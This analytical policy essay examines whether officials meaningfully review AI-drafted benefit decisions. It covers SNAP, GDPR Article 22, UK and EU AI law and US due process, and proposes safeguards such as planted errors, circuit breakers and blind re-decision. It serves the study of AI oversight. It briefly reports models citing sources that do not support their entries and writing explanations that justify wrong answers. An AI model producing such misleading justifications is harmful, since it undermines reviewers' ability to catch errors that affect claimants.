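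Ho, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation as Due Process*, argue that federal rules require merit staff to determine benefits while also requiring agencies to outsource technology, which leaves states unsure when the technology is making the determination. They add that states can be forced to break either the staffing rules or the deadlines. During the pandemic, unemployment claims reached as much as 33 times their normal level. One state estimated that it needed at least three times as many staff, but its workforce grew by only 42%. An agency in that position can formally meet both requirements by having software do the work and a civil servant sign the decision.

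### Could a contractor sign instead?

States may soon be able to have someone other than a civil servant sign. In May 2026, the USDA Food and Nutrition Service invited states to propose demonstration projects in which non-merit staff certify households (*Merit Personnel and Waivers*, 2026). The federal personnel office had advised in 2025 that states could choose their staffing methods where no other law specifies one. The SNAP statute does specify one, so the Service is still reviewing how that advice fits with the statute and says updated guidance is forthcoming.

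The May memo doesn't cover AI, but under the two policies together, a company might supply both the model that drafts decisions and the workers who approve them. Those workers would lack a civil servant's protection if they slowed the process by disagreeing.

Congress has considered going further. The farm bill that the House passed 224–200 in April 2026 would let states use non-merit staff for certification during emergencies, staff shortages and surges in applications. APHSA's *2026 Proposed Farm Bill* (2026) lists another trigger, a payment error rate of 6% or more. The national rate is well above that, so many states would qualify. FRAC (2026), an anti-hunger group, opposes the change. It acknowledges that the bill would bar financial conflicts of interest and explicit incentives to deny benefits, but objects that using contractors would no longer count as a "major change", which would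 weaken federal oversight. In June, senators introduced a separate bill, the *SNAP Staffing Flexibility Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), to allow "blended workforces".

The compromise that negotiators released on December 6 may be narrower. The Senate Agriculture Committee's *Farm, Food, and National Security Act of 2026* (2026) contains a "staffing flexibility demonstration project", a title that suggests a trial rather than a permanent permission. According to MPR News' *U.S. farm bill text released, calls for food-aid program renewal* (2026), the compromise would also delay by two years the law that makes states pay for high error rates, which would postpone one of the pressures on officials to refuse doubtful cases. Congress hasn't yet voted on the compromise, so merit staff must still certify households unless a state has approval for a demonstration project.

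### When a draft is already the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects. Refusing someone a benefit clearly has such effects, and an official's signature does not by itself take the decision outside the rule. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent, and automation that a national law authorises with suitable safeguards. Germany's social code, for example, allows fully automated benefit decisions when nothing about the case requires an official to handle it.

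Adding a human reviewer isn't enough to take an agency's decision outside Article 22. In guidelines from 2018, Europe's data protection authorities advised that a decision is still solely automated if someone routinely applies the software's output without any actual influence on the result. They added that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal reasoned similarly in 2023, when it ruled for drivers whose accounts Uber had closed over suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that their role was little more than symbolic.

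The EU's highest court went further in December 2023, holding that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The case involved SCHUFA, a German company that calculates scores predicting whether people will repay their debts. A lender turned a woman down after seeing her score, and she asked SCHUFA for the data and reasoning behind it. The company gave only general information and argued that the lender had made the decision. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal almost every time. The EU court also saw a gap in protection if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, because the lender couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated and SCHUFA wouldn't have to.

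Suppose a European benefit office uses a model to draft refusals, and officials sign 990 of every 1,000 unchanged after about a minute each. The draft looks like the real decision under the court's reasoning, because it proposes an outcome that nearly always takes effect. It probably wouldn't help the office much to argue that SCHUFA involved two organisations, each of which could send the woman to the other, while a benefit claimant deals with one agency that must answer for everything. Article 22 applies directly to an agency whose staff add nothing to its software's output.

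A better defence is that the officials checked the drafts and found them correct. The 99% agreement can't show whether they did, just as a low override rate can't show whether reviewers are careless. The office would need other evidence, such as records of which documents officials opened. If it had none, it could still comply with Article 22 by relying on a national law that authorised automated refusals and protected claimants, but it would have to admit that its refusals were automated.

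SCHUFA's reasoning fits a summary less well, because a summary usually proposes no outcome for the official to draw on. It can fit a queue better, because a model's ranking that nearly always determines who gets a scarce housing place has much the same effect on the decision as the credit score had in SCHUFA.

### Britain's test of meaningful involvement

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the new rules, which took effect in February 2026, a decision is solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement". Agencies now have more freedom to make such decisions, but they must tell the person about the decision, let them respond and contest the result, and provide human intervention on request. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data such as health records, as decisions on most disability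 claims do.

The Act mostly leaves "meaningful" undefined. It requires decision-makers to consider how far profiling produced the result, and lets ministers specify what counts. Guidance on AI from the ICO, the data protection regulator, is more detailed. Reviewers must be actively involved rather than making a token gesture, have the authority and competence to go against the system's recommendation, and weigh that recommendation alongside other relevant information. The ICO wrote this guidance before the 2025 Act and has been revising it. A referee with nine minutes to review a long hearing might have the authority to reject a recommendation but not enough time to weigh it against the other evidence.

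Under this test, if the official's involvement is meaningful, the claimant loses the safeguards that come with automated decisions, including the right under data protection law to ask for a person to review the decision, though the ordinary appeals process remains available. Agencies therefore have a legal incentive to describe a quick review as meaningful.

British benefit decisions don't always need a signature, because the Social Security Act 1998 lets a computer make them as long as an official is responsible for operating it. In March 2025 a minister told Parliament that the Department for Work and Pensions had deployed 58 automations, 38 of them still active, which had handled 44.46 million claims. Counsel, a magazine for barristers, argues that a fully automated process with little human oversight could still breach the 1998 Act or amount to unlawful delegation, where the legally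 responsible body hands its decision to someone or something else. It also notes that claimants are entitled to a written explanation of any decision they can appeal. An official who has only approved a draft may struggle to provide that explanation.

### The opinion on the Home Office's summaries

The barristers Robin Allen, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson argue in a legal opinion that parts of the Home Office's use of two asylum tools are likely to be unlawful, even though an official decides every claim. *Legal opinion argues Home Office's use of AI in determining asylum claims*, from the Electronic Immigration Network, reports their reasoning that both tools write new text for the official to consider and so can filter out facts on which the claim depends.

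Several established rules of British public law could then apply. Officials must take all relevant evidence into account, which they may fail to do if they rely on a summary instead of the full record. If the summary is wrong, the decision may rest on a material error of fact. The department also has a duty to make reasonable inquiries before it acts, known as the Tameside duty after a 1976 case. The barristers think this could require it to investigate the tools' accuracy, their effect on decisions, the risk of bias, and whether something other than AI would save as much time. They also point out that without a published equality assessment the department can't show that it has met its duty to consider discrimination.

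The barristers conclude that applicants have a right to know that the department is using AI and to see the summary. This is the strongest part of the opinion because it doesn't depend on what the official was thinking. The argument about relevant evidence is weaker if officials read the whole transcript, as the department says they must. But even then, an applicant could spot a mistake in the summary that the official had missed.

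The opinion is advice that opponents of the tools paid for, and a court might treat a summary like a briefing from a colleague. English courts already let ministers decide from civil servants' briefings instead of reading every document. But a decision can be unlawful if the briefing left out something the minister was legally required to consider. On that reasoning, the summary in the earlier example that omitted the father's request to stay on day shifts could undermine the ruling, even if the referee read it carefully.

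### The EU AI Act names automation bias

The EU AI Act classifies software as high-risk if public authorities use it to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, withdraw or reclaim them. Article 14 requires developers to design such systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, override it and stop the system. The design must also enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, particularly when a system makes recommendations for a person to decide on. The agency must assign oversight to people with the necessary training, authority and support, and tell claimants that it is using the system.

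Signing without checking would be hard to reconcile with these duties. But the Act sets no minimum share of errors that a reviewer must catch, and being aware of automation bias doesn't prevent it. The doctors in the Pakistani trial did worse with flawed advice despite their AI training. The Act requires two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it for some uses of face recognition, but it has no such rule for benefits.

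Some containment designs might fall outside the high-risk rules. The Act exempts a system that only performs a preparatory task and doesn't materially influence the outcome. The developer of a summary tool could argue that it qualifies, but this would be much harder to argue for a tool that drafts refusals. The exemption isn't available if the system profiles people, for instance by evaluating their health or finances.

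None of this protects claimants yet. The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as benefits. The Act as passed in 2024 gives public authorities until August 2030 to make systems they already use comply, unless the design changes significantly before then.

### Federal AI rules and the right to a hearing

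A White House memorandum from April 2025, M-25-21, governs how US federal agencies use AI. It treats AI as high-impact when the output is a "principal basis" for a decision that significantly affects, for example, someone's access to government benefits. Agencies must test high-impact tools before using them, assess their likely effects, monitor them, train the staff who operate them, provide suitable human oversight and give people a way to appeal. They had until April 2026 to comply, and must stop using tools that fall short unless a senior official grants a waiver.

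Like the SCHUFA ruling, the "principal basis" test concerns how much the decision rests on the software, so an official's signature doesn't automatically exempt a tool from the rules. An agency could still claim that its officials' judgement was the principal basis and the draft only helped. The memorandum binds federal agencies, not the states that run SNAP and unemployment insurance, and a claimant generally can't sue to enforce it.

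In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), New York residents challenged the practice of stopping welfare payments first and holding a full hearing later. The Supreme Court ruled that the Constitution requires states to hold a hearing before they stop the payments. The state must give recipients notice and reasons, and let them present their case in person and question opposing witnesses. An impartial decision-maker must then decide using only the law and the evidence from the hearing, and explain the decision.

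*Goldberg* regulates the hearing much more closely than the decision that leads to it. A caseworker may propose to end a family's benefits after a glance at the model's draft, because the hearing is the constitutional safeguard against mistakes. The ruling covered people already receiving welfare and left open what the state owes first-time applicants. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Court let the government stop disability benefits before a hearing. It told judges to weigh the person's interest, the risk of a wrongful loss along with the value of extra safeguards, and the cost to the government.

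A nominal signature is more serious at the hearing itself. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the Supreme Court held that "the one who decides must hear". Assistants may sift and analyse the evidence, but the responsible officer has to consider it. A referee who sat through a hearing and then signed a model's ruling unread would not have decided the case. However, when the dispute returned in 1941, the Court ruled that litigants generally can't question officials about how they reached their decisions. A claimant would therefore need other evidence, such as a log showing that the referee approved the draft eight seconds after opening it.

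Ho and colleagues offer a way around this problem. Under *Mathews*, a court has to consider the risk that a procedure will wrongly deprive someone of benefits. They argue that an agency can't know that risk unless it measures how often its staff and software get cases wrong, so adopting AI without an evaluation probably violates due process and is probably also arbitrary under administrative law. This is a scholarly argument rather than settled law, but if courts accept it, a family could challenge the agency's failure to test the whole process without proving what one official did or didn't read.

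### Can oversight rules make things worse?

Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, thinks laws that rely on human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that people mostly can't do what the policies require, such as judging an algorithm's advice and overriding it when it is bad. By assuming that they can, the policies give agencies permission to use flawed tools that the public might otherwise reject. When a tool then fails, blame falls on the frontline official who approved its output rather than on the people who bought it.

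Much of the evidence supports Green's first point. The Los Angeles caseworkers caught only about 18% of the wrong suggestions. Spatola (2026), a social psychologist, reports in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that tools that give direct answers led people to rely on them more over time, and that this reliance made even obvious errors harder to notice. He warns that oversight can become "procedural theater". But Green's claim is too broad if it covers every kind of review. Reviewers often catch errors in cases they know well, so a law can reasonably expect an official to notice when a draft contradicts an interview they held that morning.

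His second point is harder to test, since nobody can observe which tools agencies would have bought if the law hadn't offered oversight as a safeguard. But it fits how agencies defend themselves. Michigan answers concerns about MiCARA by saying that a specialist remains responsible for every decision, and the Home Office answers critics of its summaries by saying that officials must read all the evidence. Both statements may be true, but neither includes the share of errors that reviewers catch.

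The best reply to Green is that legal duties are useful even when officials carry them out badly. A duty to review gives the agency a reason to keep the draft, the final decision and the name of the official who approved it. If the review didn't happen, the claimant has a ground for appeal that wouldn't exist if the law let the model decide alone. Managers also have a reason to allow time for review, because the agency could lose in court. Uber's drivers won partly because European law requires human involvement to be real. Without that requirement, the company wouldn't have had to show what its reviewers did.

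This is a good reason to keep the duties, but only if claimants can get the records. SNAP households may examine the documents the agency will use at their hearing, but a state could argue that a model's draft isn't one of them. Asylum applicants in Britain don't even learn that there was a summary. Green would also object that a successful appeal comes after the harm. More than eight years after Michigan stopped relying on the MiDAS software alone, a court approved compensation for some of the people it had affected.

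## Which safeguards keep the review real?

Officials who are legally required to review a draft can still miss its errors. An agency can try to help them catch more errors by changing what they see and when they see it. It can also assume they will miss errors and limit how many people each one affects. It needs to do both, because experiments on helping reviewers catch more errors have had modest and sometimes disappointing results.

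### Deciding before seeing the draft

Officials who see a draft first may anchor on it. To prevent this, the agency can hide the draft until the official has read the evidence and recorded a provisional decision with a short reason.

Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, tested this order with invented criminal cases. In their first experiment, 150 people in Spain read witness statements and rated three defendants' probability of guilt as high, medium or low. They also saw an assessment from a supposed AI system, which was wrong about the last defendant. About half gave their own judgement before seeing the assessment, and the rest did so afterwards. Everyone also had to confirm or change the AI's assessment.

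| Share who were right when the AI was wrong | Judged first | Saw the AI first |
|---|---|---|
| Giving their own judgement | 66% | 37% |
| Confirming or changing the AI's assessment | 43% | 34% |

Participants who judged first made much better initial judgements, but most of that advantage disappeared once they saw the wrong assessment, and the remaining gap could be due to chance. Only 17% of participants accepted the wrong assessment outright, while nearly half settled on "medium". In a second experiment, with 260 people and clearer cases, judging first made almost no difference to the final answers. Of those who judged first, 31% got all three misleading cases right, compared with 30% of the others.

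An agency loses most of the benefit of a provisional decision if the official can quietly overwrite it after reading the draft. A better design keeps both the decision and the draft on record and sends disagreements to a second official. Agudo and colleagues recommend a similar design, in which the AI gives a second opinion and another person or a committee settles any conflict.

Deciding before seeing the model's answer can also reduce accuracy when the model is good. In *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), 70 American doctors worked through patient histories with a customised GPT-4. Doctors who saw the model's answer first scored 85% and those who answered first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. Doctors without AI scored 75%. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, doctors who saw the model's answer first scored about nine points higher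 than those who answered first.

The order also affected the model. When doctors gave it their three diagnoses first, its supposedly independent list included all three in 48% of sampled cases, compared with 3% when they didn't. An agency should therefore generate the draft without giving the model the official's decision.

In that trial, answering first added about a minute to cases that otherwise took ten and a half minutes, and the difference could be due to chance. It would add much more time in a benefit office, because the official has to read the file instead of a summary. The method makes most sense for refusals and disputed facts.

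Other techniques for making people think before they accept an answer have a mixed record. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three such techniques failed to reduce bias in judgements about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *Who Does What?*, a review of the roles people give language models, notes that some of these techniques may worsen automation bias.

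Asking officials a single well-chosen question may help. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review AI plans for writing tasks. Asking them to identify a plan's hidden assumptions reduced overreliance without adding to their mental load. Adding a question about what would happen if a step changed may have cancelled the benefit, even though participants thought that question was more helpful. An agency should therefore choose prompts by the errors they help officials catch, not by what staff say they like. For the father who quit over night shifts, a useful question would be what the draft assumes about his efforts to keep the job.

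### Linking statements to their sources

An official can check a summary faster if the software links each statement to its source. A link alone isn't enough, because many people never open it. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), only 42% of the 197 people who saw citations checked at least one. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) warns that people may treat links as a sign of credibility and skip the check.

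Showing the passage itself works better. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had people check facts that a model had supposedly extracted from articles about threatened animals. On average, 30% were deliberately wrong. Some participants had the whole article, some its three most relevant paragraphs, and others a language model's explanation of the answer. The paragraphs were faster to use than the article and about as accurate. The explanations were also fast, but people who read them missed more errors. The researchers had told the model to justify each answer, right or wrong, so its explanations resembled the reasons in a drafted refusal. For complicated answers, the whole document may still be safer.

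More precise links to the evidence may help further. *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification* (2026) describes a tool that splits each sentence into separate claims and shows the evidence for or against each one. In a user study, it performed better than a tool with ordinary citations. In *HoT* (2025), 63 students checked answers about 15 seconds faster when the software highlighted the supporting facts, although earlier research found that poor highlighting makes people less accurate.

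Reviewers still need source passages when the model is stronger. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) compared seven models and found that the more capable ones made fewer mistakes, but their explanations didn't make the remaining mistakes easier to detect. Adding relevant outside information helped, but rewording the explanations didn't.

The agency still needs an automatic check of each quotation, because a model can cite a page for something that isn't there. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM)* (2025), researchers planted errors in a table and asked a model to check it. The model approved nine of ten wrong publication dates and cited pages to support entries in the wrong row or column.

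Source links take little staff time once the software exists, but they don't show what the summary leaves out. Irons and colleagues used the model's own answer to search for relevant paragraphs. That kind of search would find the father's resignation, which the summary mentions, but could miss page 31, where he says he asked to stay on days. To find that page, the software would have to base its search of the transcript on the legal question, such as what he did to keep his job, rather than on the summary.

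### Removing the recommendation or adding a warning

A tool could give the official the facts and the relevant rules but no proposed outcome. In the closest test, *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) asked 400 people to answer logic questions and estimate how many beans were in a jar, then showed them GPT-4o's advice, which was often wrong. One version of the advice left out the conclusion, so people had to work out what it implied. People who saw this version were better at keeping their own answer when the advice was bad, but they took longer and, on some measures, ignored more good advice.

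That version still argued for a particular answer, so it is only a rough guide to how officials would use a neutral list of facts. Research cited in *AI Watchdog* also found that showing people part of a solution protected them less than showing all of it, perhaps because they can check a complete solution. An agency could therefore show the full benefit calculation but leave out any recommendation on questions such as credibility or good cause.

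Warnings are the easiest safeguard to add, but the evidence for them is weak. In the same experiment, a sentence reminding people to verify the advice helped them use it better on the logic questions but not on the estimates. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) had people classify invented tissue samples with help from a biased AI. Telling them the AI was wrong 20% of the time made them more careful than telling them it was right 80% of the time. But in another of their experiments, people who used the AI with a warning still made more errors than people who worked without the AI.

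These experiments were short, and Bo and colleagues expect users to start ignoring a notice that appears every time. A specific warning, such as "this tool misread the pay period on 6 of the last 200 pay stubs", would probably work better than a general one, though that needs testing.

### Planting errors and protecting review time

Airport security software adds images of weapons to X-rays of ordinary bags to test whether screeners notice them. A benefit agency could copy some closed cases, put errors in the drafts, and mix these test cases with officials' daily work. Its software would have to block the test cases from producing a payment or a letter.

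Planting errors in cases directly measures how often officials catch them. If officials catch 15 of 60 planted errors in a month, the estimated catch rate is 25%, and the true rate is probably between 16% and 37%. If each case takes 15 minutes to prepare and 25 to review, the test takes 40 hours.

An agency needs to measure automation bias among its own staff because laboratory results may not apply to them. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that automation bias was much weaker, or absent, when experts did tasks that matched their real work. Many of the studies that found the bias used paid online participants with no stake in the result.

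Planted errors have to look real. Irons and colleagues edited their wrong answers to match the right ones in format and detail, so that nobody could spot them by style. Even then, the test covers only the mistakes somebody thought to plant. Measuring officials' attention also doesn't necessarily improve it.

An agency protects review time by limiting how many cases an official must finish in a day and leaving review speed out of performance targets. Nobody can check a five-hour hearing without enough time. But *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes the research on time pressure and automation bias as inconclusive, so an agency can't assume that officials will catch more errors if they get another ten minutes per case.

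Making corrections easier may be as important. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions when correcting them took extra effort. If an official can approve a draft with one click but has to fill in a form to change it, the agency is encouraging approval.

### Caps, staged rollout and circuit breakers

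A volume cap, which forces an independent check after a set number of decisions, works even if officials catch nothing. Suppose the agency changes its rule on medical deductions, allows 100 decisions under the new version, and then has another official redo ten of them. The first check would reveal a change that spoiled every decision, and if the change spoiled one in ten, the ten checks would find at least one error about two times in three. At an hour a case, the next family has to wait ten hours for the checks to finish. A single cap on all decisions would be much weaker, because a fault affecting ten cases a day would stay far below it.

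In a staged rollout, the agency starts with a small share of cases and expands only if the results are good. Starting with 5% of 10,000 monthly cases exposes 500 families to the new tool in the first month. If the agency chooses those cases at random, it can also compare them fairly with the rest. Rare faults can still go unnoticed, since a fault that affects one case in 200 would appear in only two or three of the 500. The agency needs to repeat the staged rollout for each new version of the model.

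A circuit breaker halts processing when a number passes a preset limit. Suppose an office decides 500 cases a day and normally refuses 150. Chance alone would move daily refusals between about 130 and 170 on most days, so a limit of 180 would rarely stop work by accident. But a fault that wrongly refused ten more families a day would raise the average only to 160, and could run for about two months before a day's refusals passed the limit.

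The same fault is obvious in a smaller group. If all ten families are among the 20 a day whose cases involve medical deductions, refusals in that group jump from about 6 to 16. A limit of 13 would stop the refusals the same day. Watching smaller groups also causes more false alarms. An agency that watched 25 such groups would have one about every six weeks.

Circuit breakers on override rates should respond to falls as well as rises. A sudden rise suggests a fault in the model. A fall could mean that the model has improved or that officials have stopped reading, and checking whether they catch planted errors can show which. Any tripped breaker has to stop the work without waiting for a senior manager's permission. Robodebt continued for almost three years after its errors became public.

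### Comparison cases and blind re-decision

An agency that uses a model for every case eventually has nothing to compare it with. If refusals rise, managers can't tell whether the model is at fault or the applicants have changed. Having officials decide a random 5% of cases without the model gives managers a baseline and keeps staff in practice for days when the model is unavailable.

The baseline takes time to become precise. With 500 comparison cases and 9,500 others each month, the agency could reliably detect differences in refusal rates of about four percentage points or more after one month, and a little over one point after a year. If the model is helpful, families in the comparison group may get slower or less accurate decisions, so the agency should hold their cases to the same deadlines.

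The agency needs blind re-decision to check which decisions were right, because refusal rates don't show this. A second official decides a sampled case afresh from the original documents, without seeing the model's output or the first decision, and someone else settles any disagreement. Unlike appeals, a random sample also finds families who received too much. Blind re-decision takes a lot of staff time, because each case takes as long as an unaided decision. Two officials can also reasonably disagree about good cause, so not every difference is an error.

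A clean sample proves less than it may seem to. If 1% of decisions are wrong, the chance that 300 random cases contain no errors is

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

or just under 5%. Finding none therefore puts the error rate below about 1%, with 95% confidence. A shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of cases. In an office that decides 10,000 cases a month, a rate just under 1% could still mean almost 100 wrong decisions. If the sample contained three errors, the rate could be as high as about 2.6%. These limits assume that the second official finds every error. If they find only 80%, the 1% limit becomes 1.25%.

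Random samples also often miss faults confined to a rare group. Suppose 50 of the 10,000 cases involve self-employed parents with a disability, and the model gets five of those wrong. A random sample of 300 from all the cases has a 14% chance of including any of the five. If the agency re-decides 30 of the 50, it has a 99% chance of finding at least one. The agency therefore needs separate samples from groups with unusual rules, as well as a general one.

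### Should refusals need more human work than approvals?

An agency could let the model speed up approvals but require a fresh human decision for every refusal, reduction or fraud finding. An official would make that decision from the file, without being given a refusal drafted by the model. In SNAP, a civil servant would still have to certify the approvals.

This unequal treatment makes sense because wrongful refusals do immediate harm and few people appeal them, because SNAP's error penalty already favours refusals, and because the Greek teachers deferred more to an AI label when the mark was too harsh. The rule would also have limited Robodebt to as many cases as staff could investigate.

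The main objection is that families may have to repay money they received by mistake. SNAP households generally owe an overpayment even when the agency caused it. The family whose weekly wage the model recorded as two weeks' pay received $408 a month too much and would owe $2,448 after six months. If it later qualified for $408 a month and the state withheld a tenth of that, repayment would take five years.

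An approved award can also be too low. The family whose lease the model misread got $644 instead of $679, and a system that treated the case as an approval would give it only the quicker review. The rule should therefore cover any award smaller than the one the applicant's own figures would produce.

Unequal authority is still worthwhile if the agency promptly re-decides a sample of approvals. If the agency found the wage error after one month, the family would owe $408. Without these checks, the agency would prevent some wrongful refusals but leave other families with debts they discover much later.

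### The Center for Democracy & Technology's recommendations

Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban wrote their 2025 recommendations for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US non-profit, and a network of benefits advocates. They begin by asking whether an agency should use an algorithm at all, and they want benefit recipients to take part in that decision and in later oversight. They acknowledge that existing research doesn't establish which kinds of human review work best for benefits.

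Their advice on what officials see has mixed support. They recommend experimenting with the order of information, and cite Agudo and colleagues for the claim that wrong advice does less harm when staff make their own judgement before seeing it. Agudo and colleagues' experiments support this for the first judgement, but found no significant improvement in the final answer. Their recommendation to show the raw data beside the AI's interpretation has better support, since people in Irons and colleagues' experiment found errors about as well with source passages as with the full document.

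Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban also want staff to see which factors influenced the AI and how confident it was. This could backfire. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban warn that unnecessary explanations can do harm, and they advise agencies to test what staff find helpful. Testing which errors staff catch would be better, because participants in the writing experiment misjudged their prompts.

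Their advice on managing the whole system is more convincing, although much of it rests on past failures rather than experiments. They recommend:

- increasing staff and review time as the number of automated outputs grows;
- investigating when officials suddenly override the AI less often;
- giving managers dashboards that show, for example, a surge in notices about one issue;
- having senior staff fix a recurring fault in the system, so that caseworkers don't have to correct it case by case;
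- keeping a process that people can run without the AI.

A dashboard like that could have exposed the surge in MiDAS fraud findings.

They also suggest that agencies consider presuming that applicants qualify when oversight falls behind and delays decisions. This would shift the burden of understaffing from families waiting for help to the agency. But if the agency later reclaims the money, families would still bear some of that burden. The proposal would work best with a rule against recovering payments made only because the agency was late. In SNAP, that would probably require changing federal rules.

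### An illustration with 10,000 cases a month

The following configuration is invented for illustration and has not been tested as a standard. An agency decides 10,000 cases a month, or 500 each working day, and refuses or reduces benefits in 30% of them. An unaided decision takes an hour. Checking a likely approval with a linked summary takes 25 minutes. For a possible refusal, the official decides from the file and then spends five minutes comparing the result with the model's.

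| Work | Cases | Minutes each | Hours a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely approvals, checked with the model's draft | 6,650 | 25 | 2,771 |
| Possible refusals, reductions and fraud findings, decided afresh | 2,850 | 65 | 3,088 |
| Comparison cases without the model | 500 | 60 | 500 |
| Blind re-decision of random cases | 300 | 60 | 300 |
| Blind re-decision in rare groups | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Checks at volume caps | 40 | 60 | 40 |
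| Planted errors, including preparation | 60 | 40 | 40 |
| Investigating corrections and disagreements | | | 160 |
| **Total** | | | **6,959** |

Deciding every case by hand would take 10,000 hours, or about 71 officials working 140 hours a month. With the safeguards, the agency would need about 50. If officials only checked each draft for 25 minutes, the work would take 4,167 hours, so the safeguards use up nearly half of the time that could be saved. About two-thirds of that added time goes to deciding refusals afresh.

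The agency also sets limits in advance:

| Signal | Limit | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Corrections or disagreements about one rule | 5 | Pause cases that use the rule |
| Refusals in a day | More than 180 | Hold refusals and check a sample |
| Refusals in a group of about 20 daily cases | 13 | Hold refusals in that group |
| Decisions after a change to a rule or model | 100 | Wait for ten clean re-decisions |
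| Errors with the same cause in the random sample | 2 | Pause cases of that kind |
| All errors in the month's random sample | 12 of 300 | Return to an earlier stage of the rollout |
| Planted errors caught | Fewer than 30 of 60 | Double the random sample |

While refusals are on hold, the agency keeps paying existing recipients and has officials decide new applications by hand before their deadlines. The limit of 12 errors would trip by chance in about one month in 50 if the true error rate were 2%, and in about four months out of five if it were 5%. The planted-error limit is hard to meet. At the catch rate Gosciak and colleagues measured in Los Angeles, officials would find only about 11 of 60 planted errors, so the agency should budget another 300 hours for deciding cases again.

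Suppose a new fault overpays ten families a day. If officials catch a fifth of the wrong drafts, the limit of five corrections stops the fault after about 20 wrong payments. If they catch none, the random sample includes an affected case roughly every three working days. As long as the agency re-decides 15 cases each day instead of 300 at the end of the month, the second matching error would come after about 67 wrong payments. But if the mistake came from the agency's policy manual, as Michigan's income averaging did, the second official would probably repeat it, and neither limit would stop the payments.
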